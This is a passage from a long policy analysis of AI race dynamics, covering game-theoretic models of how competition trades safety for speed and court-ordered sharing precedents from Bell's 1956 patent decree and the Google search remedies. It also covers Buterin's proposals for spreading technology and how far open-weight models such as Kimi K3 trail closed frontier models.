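Money can't remove all enmity between rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the belief that the first country to build AI of human level or above could gain global dominance. A government that believes this about its rival will not accept a share of the profits as compensation. The paper adds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so enmity may partly depend on how prominently the United States announces a race. Two companies under the same courts probably have less to fear from each other than two great powers do.

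*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which the leader shares other discoveries with the laggard and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the rewards of being ahead are high, this prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. Sharing makes the race safer here because one competitor leaves it, whereas parity policy aims to keep competitors at comparable levels.

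### When luck plays a part

Chance plays no part in the 2013 model, so the higher score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance to a race between two states. If one state's score is higher by k, its odds of winning are exp(mk) to 1, where m is called *decisiveness*. An advantage of 0.1 wins 60% of the time at m = 4 and 88% of the time at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches its value in the 2013 model, min(1, D/e).

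The difference is greatest when rivals are exactly level. In the 2013 model, D = 0 means no safety at all and certain disaster. When luck also affects the outcome, the solution for two equal states is s = min(1, 2/(me)). For an enmity of 0.5, this gives complete safety at m = 4 but only 0.2 at m = 20. A close race is therefore dangerous when a small improvement in performance settles it. If the outcome is mostly luck, giving up safety raises a state's chance of winning too little to be worthwhile.

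Decisiveness also changes the value of openness about capabilities. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, it reduces risk, because a weak laggard that learns how far behind it is stops cutting corners. Their historical example is the missile race of the 1950s, when Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving anything and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States began a rapid build-up to counter a lead that didn't exist. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their few cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

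### When catching up makes a race safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two rivals that can each deploy a technology now or wait until they understand its dangers better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up, so closing the gap raises the risk. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it deploys despite the danger, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

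This result is the best support for parity from the successors of the 2013 model. It applies to bitter enemies a moderate distance apart in the race, which describes the United States and China better than it describes Anthropic and OpenAI. It differs from the 2013 result because in the original model a laggard can threaten to take risks but never wins, so its recklessness does no harm.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model players who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A sponsor such as a government can make compute cheaper for one of them. Whom the sponsor should subsidize, if anyone, depends mainly on whether AI gets harder to make safe as it gets more capable. If it gets much harder, helping the weaker player narrows the gap and leads both to skimp on safety, so a subsidy to the stronger player does less damage. In the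 most severe cases, no subsidy is best. If safety comes easily, or customers insist on it, closing the gap can help, because the weaker player no longer has to skimp on safety to keep up.

They also found that a large enough subsidy to a single player brings the chance of disaster close to zero. The favoured player then has so much compute that its competitors can't threaten it, so it can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy to the same player can raise the chance of disaster. They solved their equations numerically at many settings instead of proving general results, and they did not account for any harm from the monopoly that the large subsidy creates.

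### Work from 2026

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching advanced AI first has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources reduces the risk when there are few firms and increases it when there are many. A public programme that supplies compute could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how many competitors it creates.

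*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how competition between labs affects the risk of catastrophe in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much compute to put into research. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but moving faster adds to a risk that all the labs share. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. A common speed rule for all three labs in the three-lab race would lengthen the period from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

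Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at that speed. The model's comparisons are therefore more informative than its percentages. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time, so the contest is far from winner-takes-all. Labs race anyway because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning lowers the risk with three labs to 49%, and publishing all findings immediately and in full would remove the contest.

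Gan leaves out a side effect of sharing. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike. But they also find that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, reaches the most favourable result for level rivals. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, between 0 and 1, while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the rate of danger from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety knowledge is an equilibrium,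 and both firms always racing at full speed is not. In between, either outcome is possible. For α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

When the danger is large enough, the leader may slow down or stop until the follower catches up, after which both advance at the speed of safety research. It gives up its lead because a rival that has drawn level has something to lose and will hold back too. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing permanently.

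Restraint is possible in this model because the firms can react to each other. The teams in the 2013 model chose only once, so none could reward another's caution or punish a lack of it. A truce is harder to keep when firms hide internal models for a while before release, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds much the same for firms that can stop only once and for good. Both stop at a definite point if each sees immediately when the other stops, but they may race until disaster strikes if they find out too slowly.

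Some developers describe their position in these terms. Fudenberg and Koh quote a January 2026 exchange about pausing development. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors joined. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### Which assumptions carry the result

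The claim that closeness lowers safety depends most on the assumption of a single winner. Every race in the 2013 model ends with one team in sole possession of a transformative AI, however close the runner-up was, so the model can't show whether the multipolar outcome that parity policies aim for would be safer. If two developers finished a month apart and neither could use that month to dominate the other, being first would bring little advantage and there would be little reason to cut corners. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals rapidly copy each other's methods, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep a first mover on top. In that case decisiveness and enmity are both low, and closeness does little to reduce safety. If AI research speeds itself up sharply, a short lead could become decisive and the original model would be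 more accurate, so the people most afraid of a runaway leader also have the strongest reason to worry about a close race.

The leader in the model hurries only because of its rivals, so a long lead results in complete safety. Real leaders also want revenue, fame or an early cure for a disease, so a wide lead allows them to be cautious but does not ensure that they will be. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb for fear that Germany would get one first, went on taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly going to lose the war. Jensen and colleagues concede that their result about one heavily subsidised player would not strictly hold if players valued getting advanced AI sooner for its own sake.

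There is little direct evidence on how competitors behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The results supported neither of the researchers' predictions, that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's attitudes to risk would matter.

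The patterns that did appear came from later, exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind chose it more often and players who were ahead chose it less often, although the effect of position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. This fits both the idea that a lead allows caution and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's gambling laggard. But the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment has no equivalent of a shared disaster.

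Anthropic and OpenAI provide a rough check on the model. They have been about level for months, and with D near zero the 2013 formula predicts that they would take almost no precautions. Yet OpenAI suspended some of its training and dropped a planned model in September 2026. Either the two companies don't think a few weeks can decide the present race, or they are careful for now because a visible failure would hurt them. One episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and outsiders would probably not see safety work that a company quietly skipped.

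## Court orders to share: Bell's patents and Google's search data

OpenAI could drop its promise to share because nobody else had the power to enforce it, but a court can force an unwilling company to share. No court has yet ordered a frontier developer to give rivals its models or methods, so the nearest precedents come from telephones and web search. In 1956 Bell, the American telephone monopoly, agreed to license its patents for free, and in 2025 a judge ordered Google to share search data with competitors, including AI companies.

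### The 1956 decree and Bell's patents

In the 1950s AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network. Its operating companies bought nearly all their equipment from another Bell subsidiary, Western Electric. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor in 1947. The US government sued in 1949, charging Bell with shutting other manufacturers out of the telephone equipment market and seeking to separate Western Electric from the rest of Bell.

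The two sides settled in January 1956 with a *consent decree*, which a court can enforce. Bell kept Western Electric. In return, it had to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents without royalties. It also had to license future patents at a reasonable price and stay out of businesses other than telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied whether other companies built more on Bell's inventions once they could use them freely. They measured this with patent citations. A patent lists the earlier patents it draws on, so one that cites a Bell patent probably builds on it.

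The researchers matched Bell's patents with patents that other companies owned, because citations also change with a patent's age and with fashions in its field. Each matched patent came from the same year and technical class as the Bell patent and had collected the same number of citations before the lawsuit, but it did not become free in 1956. If citations to Bell's patents rose after 1956 relative to citations to the matched patents, the decree was the likely cause.

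In the 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that follow-on innovation rose by 17%, mainly from young and small companies. A likely reason is that large electrical firms already had patents to trade with Bell, while start-ups had nothing to offer.

The gain lasted, but it appeared only outside telecommunications. A free licence allowed a manufacturer to build a better telephone switch, but the main customers for switches were Bell's own operating companies, which kept buying from Western Electric, as the decree allowed. Electronics companies could sell to anyone, and they knew that Bell could not enter their markets.

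This last point makes the 17% harder to interpret. Some of the new inventors may have responded more to the ban on Bell as a competitor than to the free patents, and the matching can't separate the two effects because both policies began together. Citations also count inventions, not sales or market shares. The decree spread Bell's knowledge widely but created no serious rival to it in telephones. This contrast between the two sectors is still informative for parity policy, because followers gained only where they could reach customers without going through the leader.

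### What Google must hand over

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in web search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Google had paid Apple, browser makers and phone companies to make its search engine the default. The contracts brought Google more queries, and it used data about what users clicked to improve its results, which attracted more users. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes Mehta as saying that Google trains one ranking system on 13 months of user data, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect.

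The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, is meant to undo part of that advantage. It lasts six years and requires Google to supply four things:

| What Google supplies | Contents | How much | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index data | An identifier and web address for each page, marks for duplicates, when Google first saw and last visited it, a spam score and a device-type flag | Within 30 days of a competitor's certification | Marginal cost |
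| User data | The user data behind two ranking systems, GLUE and RankEmbed | At least twice, with the final number up to the court | Marginal cost |
| Search results | Ranked web results and some features, such as maps and images | Five-year licence, capped at 40% of the competitor's US queries in the first year and falling afterwards | No worse than other customers get |
| Search advertisements | Text advertisements to show beside results | Five-year licence | No worse than other customers get |

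GLUE's data link queries and results to what users then did, such as clicking on a result or hovering over it. RankEmbed is a machine-learning model that helps rank pages. A rival can learn from the index data which pages exist and which are probably spam, but it must still fetch the pages itself. According to FindLaw, Google hands over the index data only once. The list of pages will therefore go out of date, and the rival will have to track changes to the web on its own.

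Mehta did not require Google to disclose its algorithms, its ranking signals or any language model it has finished training, which are the things that most resemble an AI developer's secrets. Competitors get some of the underlying data and must work out for themselves how to use it.

### Who may receive the data

The order requires Google to share only with a "Qualified Competitor". To qualify, a company must offer, or plan to offer, a search engine, search advertisements or a generative AI product in the United States. It must also show the government a plan to invest and compete "in or with" the search markets, meet data-security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to national security. The national-security condition would probably exclude Chinese developers.

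AI companies can qualify for Google's search data. Mehta wrote in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that chatbots had become a serious threat to search engines between the trial and the remedy, and that Google must not carry its dominance in search over to them. Among AI products, he limited the order to those with a main function of answering questions on a wide variety of topics, so a company whose AI only writes code would not qualify. He said OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo would have no trouble proving each year that they still meant to compete. The government had opposed this yearly check as red tape, but Mehta sided with Google because an audit might find a rogue recipient only after the damage was done.

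The order may help OpenAI at Google's expense, even though OpenAI scored higher than Google on Epoch AI's index in September 2026. Mehta aimed to reopen a market that Google had closed illegally, not to make AI developers equal.

Recipients get the data under a licence that bars them from selling or sharing it without permission from the court or its Technical Committee, a panel of five experts whose costs Google pays. They may use the user data to answer queries and to improve their own algorithms, but only for a competing search or AI product. Search results are restricted more tightly, because Mehta agreed with Google that nobody should train language models on them.

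The privacy rules have not been settled. Mehta expected the user data to contain highly sensitive information even after it was treated to protect privacy, so the government must decide on safeguards with the committee before Google releases anything. Google then has up to six months to put them in place.

### Whether it will help

Google can still pay to be the default search engine, but its contracts now end after a year and it can't make payment for one default depend on getting another. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, expects the limits on contracts to achieve little because nobody can outbid Google. Soon after the judgment, Apple signed a multi-year deal to build Google's Gemini models into its assistant, Siri. Like Bell, Google has had to share some of its inputs but has kept much of its control over access to customers.

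Sharma still thinks the shared data and results could help if prices are low, the data are recent and competitors can combine them with their own systems. But the order supplies only a small part of what a search engine needs. The Knight-Georgetown Institute is more critical. It notes that Google's index appears to be at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's, and argues that Mehta cut the government's proposals on both kinds of data so much that they may not work.

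The order for Google to share search data has not been tested yet. In January 2026 Google asked to delay the sharing until after its appeal, arguing that it could never recover trade secrets once competitors had seen them, according to PC Gamer's *People use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to*. The judgment took effect on 3 February. In May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reported that Google still didn't have to provide data, because the committee had not set out licence terms, privacy safeguards or criteria for competitors.

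Google has asked the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling. It has also asked the judges to exclude AI companies, whose products it says did not exist in the period the case covered. The government has appealed too, seeking stronger remedies. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others.

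Google and the government are still arguing over the details before Mehta. Google told him that the government's proposed terms go beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. On 16 November, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the Technical Committee considered it feasible to give AI companies search results while blocking "grounding", which usually means having a model base its answers on retrieved material. If that limit holds, it could rule out much of a chatbot's use for the results. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

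By then, more than six years will have passed since the government filed its complaint in October 2020. The Bell case took seven years from lawsuit to settlement. Leads among frontier AI developers last for months, so a lawsuit that began when one of them pulled ahead would almost certainly end too late to matter.

### A standing duty in Europe

The European Union has made sharing a permanent obligation, which avoids much of this delay. Its Digital Markets Act imposes duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, without first requiring proof that they broke competition law. One of these duties is to give competing search engines access to data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, with personal data anonymized.

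A general duty to share still needs detailed rules. Google had made an offer under the act, but almost nobody took it up, although competitors were interested, according to European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation*. In July 2026 the European Commission therefore spelled out what Google must do, in a decision of more than 300 pages. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), rival search engines and AI chatbots get daily records for five years at prices based on cost, with each user's location given by region. The Commission also rejected filtering that would have removed over 90% of the distinct queries. Small search engines have the least data of their own on rare queries, so the filter would have removed much of what rivals lacked.

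Cybernews' *Google takes EU to court over data access* (2026) reports that Google has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court and asked the judges to suspend it until they rule. If the decision stands, Google must start sharing the data by January 2027.

Google also paid for a test of the privacy rules. Woodway Assurance (2026) had testers gather public information about 98,501 named people in six countries and try to find their search records in data treated as the Commission requires. They succeeded for 0.094%, or about 93 people, and each match took three hours and cost €105 on average. Woodway concluded that the data could count as anonymous if the Commission closed certain gaps, including the lack of a standard for tools that detect names and email addresses in queries. The success rate is low, but so is the cost, and someone looking for a particular person might still think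 it worth trying.

### Buterin's case for mandatory diffusion

Bell and Google had to share because of what they had done as monopolists, but Buterin wants governments to spread technology as a general policy. In his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*, he starts from economies of scale. If an organisation with twice the resources of another makes more than twice the progress, its lead grows every year.

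Buterin names two forces that used to hold this back. Large organisations were clumsy, and knowledge spread as people changed jobs, rivals took products apart and poorer countries copied richer ones. He thinks both forces have weakened. Automation allows a few people to run a very large organisation, and a company can now let the whole world use a product while keeping all control over how it works. He proposes using policy to spread knowledge where it no longer spreads by itself.

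He points to several rules that already do this. The EU requires phones and other devices to have a common charging port, USB-C, which makes it harder to lock customers into one company's accessories. China has pressed foreign companies to transfer technology in return for access to its market. Bans on non-compete agreements let employees take their skills to a rival. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes software built on the licensed code to publish their own code on the same terms.

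Buterin also proposes two taxes. One copies the EU's carbon border levy, but its rate would depend on how proprietary a product is, falling to zero for a company that shared the technology. The other is a Harberger tax on intellectual property, in which the owner declares what the property is worth, pays tax on that value and must sell to anyone who offers it. Declaring a low value reduces the tax, but the owner risks being forced to sell at that price.

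He also supports *adversarial interoperability*, the writer Cory Doctorow's term for making products that work with another company's product without its permission, such as cheap ink cartridges for that company's printers.

None of these tools was designed for AI laboratories, and some suit them better than others. A common standard for connecting to AI models makes it easier for customers to switch, but rivals learn nothing from it about how to train a model. Copyleft binds only companies that choose to build on copyleft code. Many copyleft licences also apply only when a company distributes its software, so they would not bind a closed developer that keeps its model on its own servers.

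Job mobility fits much better, because much of the knowledge is in researchers' heads. But there is little left to gain from it in the places that matter most, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has refused to enforce non-compete agreements for well over a century. Free movement of staff is already partly why the leading developers are at similar levels. A federal court struck down a nationwide American ban on non-compete agreements in 2024, and the government gave up defending it the following year.

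Distillation is the closest thing in AI to adversarial interoperability, because a follower can do it without the leader's permission. A government could protect distillation by refusing to enforce contracts that forbid it. This would cost nothing and need no Technical Committee, but it would help careless followers as much as careful ones.

The tax on secrecy would apply directly to closed developers. Unlike a court order, it would leave them a choice. A developer could pay to keep a dangerous method secret and share the harmless ones, but it could also pay to keep a method that gave it a decisive lead. The richer the leader, the less the tax would change its behaviour, and a leader that expected to dominate the world economy would pay almost any rate. The Harberger tax could instead force a developer to sell its model to the buyer that values it most, which might be the strongest competitor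 or a hostile government.

### What an order could reach in an AI laboratory

Patents suit compulsory sharing unusually well because the owner has already had to publish the invention. The 1956 decree therefore revealed no secrets and only removed the legal barrier to using Bell's inventions. Google holds a US patent on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but its rivals all use the design anyway. Most of what separates the leading AI developers now is unpublished, including how they choose and clean data, which training recipes work at large scale, and which ideas failed. Sharing this knowledge means disclosing it, and a disclosure cannot be undone if an appeal later succeeds, as Google argued about its search data.

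Written disclosure also leaves things out, and Bell found that licensees needed teaching. In 1952, four years before the decree, Bell Labs charged companies a $25,000 advance on royalties for the right to make transistors, and it held a nine-day course to show them how. Bell had a reason to teach well because it would earn royalties on what they made. A developer that shares unwillingly has a strong incentive to hand over many documents that are accurate but useless.

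Mehta's order addresses this by letting the Technical Committee read Google's source code, question its engineers and demand documents. A regulator could appoint a similar committee to an AI laboratory, but its members would need to understand the newest research well enough to notice what was missing, and they could not have worked for the laboratory or its competitors in the previous six months. Few people would meet both conditions.

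### What sharing does to investment

An order that covers only past inventions takes away expected profits from research the company has already done. A standing duty to share applies to inventions not yet made, so it affects the decision to look for them. The 1956 decree made Bell's old patents free but still let the company charge for new ones.

A duty to share narrows a laboratory's lead only if it takes effect before rivals would have caught up anyway, and it then always lowers the return on the research, sometimes to a loss. Suppose that a laboratory can spend $6 billion on research that will earn it an extra $1 billion a month until rivals have the same methods. If rivals need nine months to catch up, the laboratory makes a profit of $3 billion. A law that forces it to share after a year changes nothing, but one that forces it to share after five months turns the profit into a loss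 of $1 billion.

Payment can solve this. If two rivals each paid $500 million a month for the four months they would otherwise have had to wait, the laboratory would again earn $9 billion. But somebody has to set the price, and a regulator can't easily know what secret research is worth. Mehta set the price of Google's data at marginal cost, which leaves out what Google spent on building its search engine. That is defensible when a company got the data partly through illegal contracts, but it would be harsh for a developer that led because it had done better research.

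Past orders to license patents do not seem to have discouraged research. Bell Labs did pioneering work on lasers, communications satellites and the Unix operating system after 1956, although it belonged to a regulated monopoly that could pay for research out of telephone charges. In the 1970s the economist F. M. Scherer compared American companies under compulsory licensing orders with others and found no sign that they spent less on research. A 2017 study by Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Petra Moser found that invention in Germany rose by about 28% in fields where the United States had licensed German patents to American firms after the First World War, perhaps because the German inventors now faced competition. But these orders mainly concerned existing patents, so they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to a duty to give away each new discovery within months, which keeping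 frontier developers level would require.

Sharing can also weaken the follower's reason to invest. The US Supreme Court warned of this in 2004, and Google makes the same complaint about its competitors. Mehta designed the licence for search results to address this problem. The 40% cap falls over five years so that competitors must build their own systems, and he refused to set the price at marginal cost partly because that would discourage new suppliers of search results. A sharing rule for AI could copy the declining cap, but followers would then get less and less help just as AI research might be speeding up.

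Whether lower investment is a drawback depends on what one fears. Antitrust law treats innovation as the goal, but someone who thinks frontier developers are moving too fast to stay safe would welcome a smaller reward for being first. For that person, Bostrom's reasons why firms might keep paying for research they must publish would count against the policy.

### Misuse by the recipients

Misuse is a bigger problem for AI than it was for either precedent. A company could do little harm with a licence to make Bell's transistors, and the worst likely result of leaked search data is a breach of privacy. Methods for training a frontier model could help someone build a system that breaks into computer networks. Buterin's essay proposes developing defensive technology as AI spreads, so that a world with many powerful actors is safer. This depends on the defences being ready when the methods spread,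 but an order with a fixed deadline would require sharing whether or not they were ready.

Mehta's system of qualified recipients is a middle course between secrecy and publication. Regulators could have AI methods shared only with a few laboratories that pass security checks, accept audits and requalify every year. That would protect against criminals far better than publication would. But each laboratory's secrets would be only as safe as they are with the least secure recipient, and gaps would narrow only among the companies that a government trusts.

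## Open-weight models from DeepSeek to Kimi K3

Some developers share their models without any court order. On 27 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3, its best model, on the download site Hugging Face. Anyone could copy them without being vetted by a committee. Open release spreads a model faster and further than any order to share has, but the developer alone decides what to release and when.

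### What followers gain from a release

A company that downloads the weights can run the model on its own machines for its own work, including AI research. It can also *fine-tune* the model, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as legal documents or the company's own code. Fine-tuning lets the company skip the most expensive stage of training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an earlier model. Fine-tuning K2.5 takes a very small fraction of that.

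Developers often publish a technical report with the weights, so followers can see which methods worked. Moonshot published one for K3, along with three of its training tools, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). But leaders read these reports too, and in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho argues that a shared method closes a gap only if followers gain more from it than the leader does. He doubts that they usually do.

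Followers rarely get the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of its data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. A follower can therefore alter the model but can't rebuild it or check what went into it. A few projects publish their data, including those of the American institute Ai2 and Switzerland's publicly funded Apertus, but their models are well behind the frontier.

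Followers also need their own compute. K3 has 2.8 trillion *parameters*, the numbers that make up the weights. At half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, so just holding the model takes at least 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on a widely used index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

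Open weights also don't give other developers everything they need to build the next model. AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments, and the weights reflect the results but don't include a record of what failed. A developer that wants to surpass K3 has to run its own experiments or wait for Moonshot's next release.

### From Llama to Kimi K3

Meta made large open models common with its Llama series. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence with restrictions. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that neither the European Union nor the Open Source Initiative recognises Llama 2 as open source. A year later Meta released Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward."

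In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for its comparable model, o1. On one measure, R1 reached the level that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier, according to *How far behind are open models?*. The Chinese search company Baidu then gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a reason.

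OpenAI followed that August with gpt-oss-120b. It scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, nine points below the closed GPT-5 and five points below an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published in July, though the gap with Alibaba's model is within the uncertainty of the scores. OpenAI gave away a model that posed little threat to its best product, much as Altman had proposed to his board in 2022.

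The table compares four open models with a leading closed model of the same period. The scores are from Epoch's May 2026 data and can differ by a few points from its September scores, because Epoch re-estimates the whole scale as new results arrive.

| Open model | Weights published | Score | Closed model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | OpenAI o3 | 147.3 | 5.1 |
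| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.8 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 9.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 6.1 |

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available, with far more parameters than DeepSeek V4's 1.6 trillion. On 1 September the best open model was five points behind the closed leader on Epoch's index. According to Mozilla, K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. It did worse on expert-graded professional work, where Anthropic's Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which under the usual Elo formula means graders would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time. Vendors ran most of these tests themselves.

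K3 also mattered more commercially than R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that K3 and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

### Distillation and its limits

Open developers have far less compute than the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Ho finds distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, the most convincing explanation for how such companies stay close to the leaders. Those answers are better training data than most of what a follower could find on the internet.

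DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show how much ability distillation transfers. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's output, solved 72.6%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters, trained the same way, solved only 28.9%, so a small model can't learn everything R1 can do. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

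Ho tentatively concludes that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further, but not far enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use, and a model still needs a lot of its own trial and error to learn to reason well.

A closed developer can ban customers who distil its models, but nobody can cut off access to downloaded weights, so anyone can distil an open model, including followers whom no closed developer would accept as customers. Some open developers apparently distilled closed models before releasing their own. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Fable, while praising "legitimate" distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

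The evidence against Moonshot is indirect. K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models, and The Decoder suggested that this fits the accusation. The public versions of those models have safeguards against misuse for hacking, so a company that copied their answers would presumably learn little about hacking. But K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot had done less work on hacking.

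If open models do rely heavily on distillation, the gap depends partly on whether the leaders give outsiders access to their best models, because followers cannot distill a model that is kept in-house. A leader would have the most reason to withhold its best model when AI was speeding up AI research, and a small lead could then grow quickly.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by taking the best open model available that day and finding the latest date on which the record-holding model was not significantly better. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and did not count the record holder as significantly better if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points. Requiring the open model's main score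 to be higher raises the lag to six months.

The real gap may be longer than even six months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder at public benchmarks, and that closed developers don't always release their best models.

DeepSeek estimated from its own results that V4 was about two months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it on nine benchmarks, including two that developers can't easily train for, and estimated that it was about eight months behind. V4 scored 90% on a well-known set of hard science questions, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a test of rewriting programs in another language, which CAISI had kept private, V4 scored 44% and Opus 60%.

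CAISI's statistical method estimates each model's ability together with each benchmark task's difficulty. It scored V4 at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. CAISI later rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as similar overall to the six-month-old GPT-5.2.

Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's time horizons and found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It estimated that the horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, the leading closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model can, and open models would catch up in about eleven months. But METR's own November estimate for leading models is a doubling every 3.6 months, slightly faster than Mozilla's rate for open models. If both rates hold, open models won't catch up.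 At METR's rate, a steady lag of 4.4 months would mean that the leading model can handle tasks 2.3 times as long as the best open model can.

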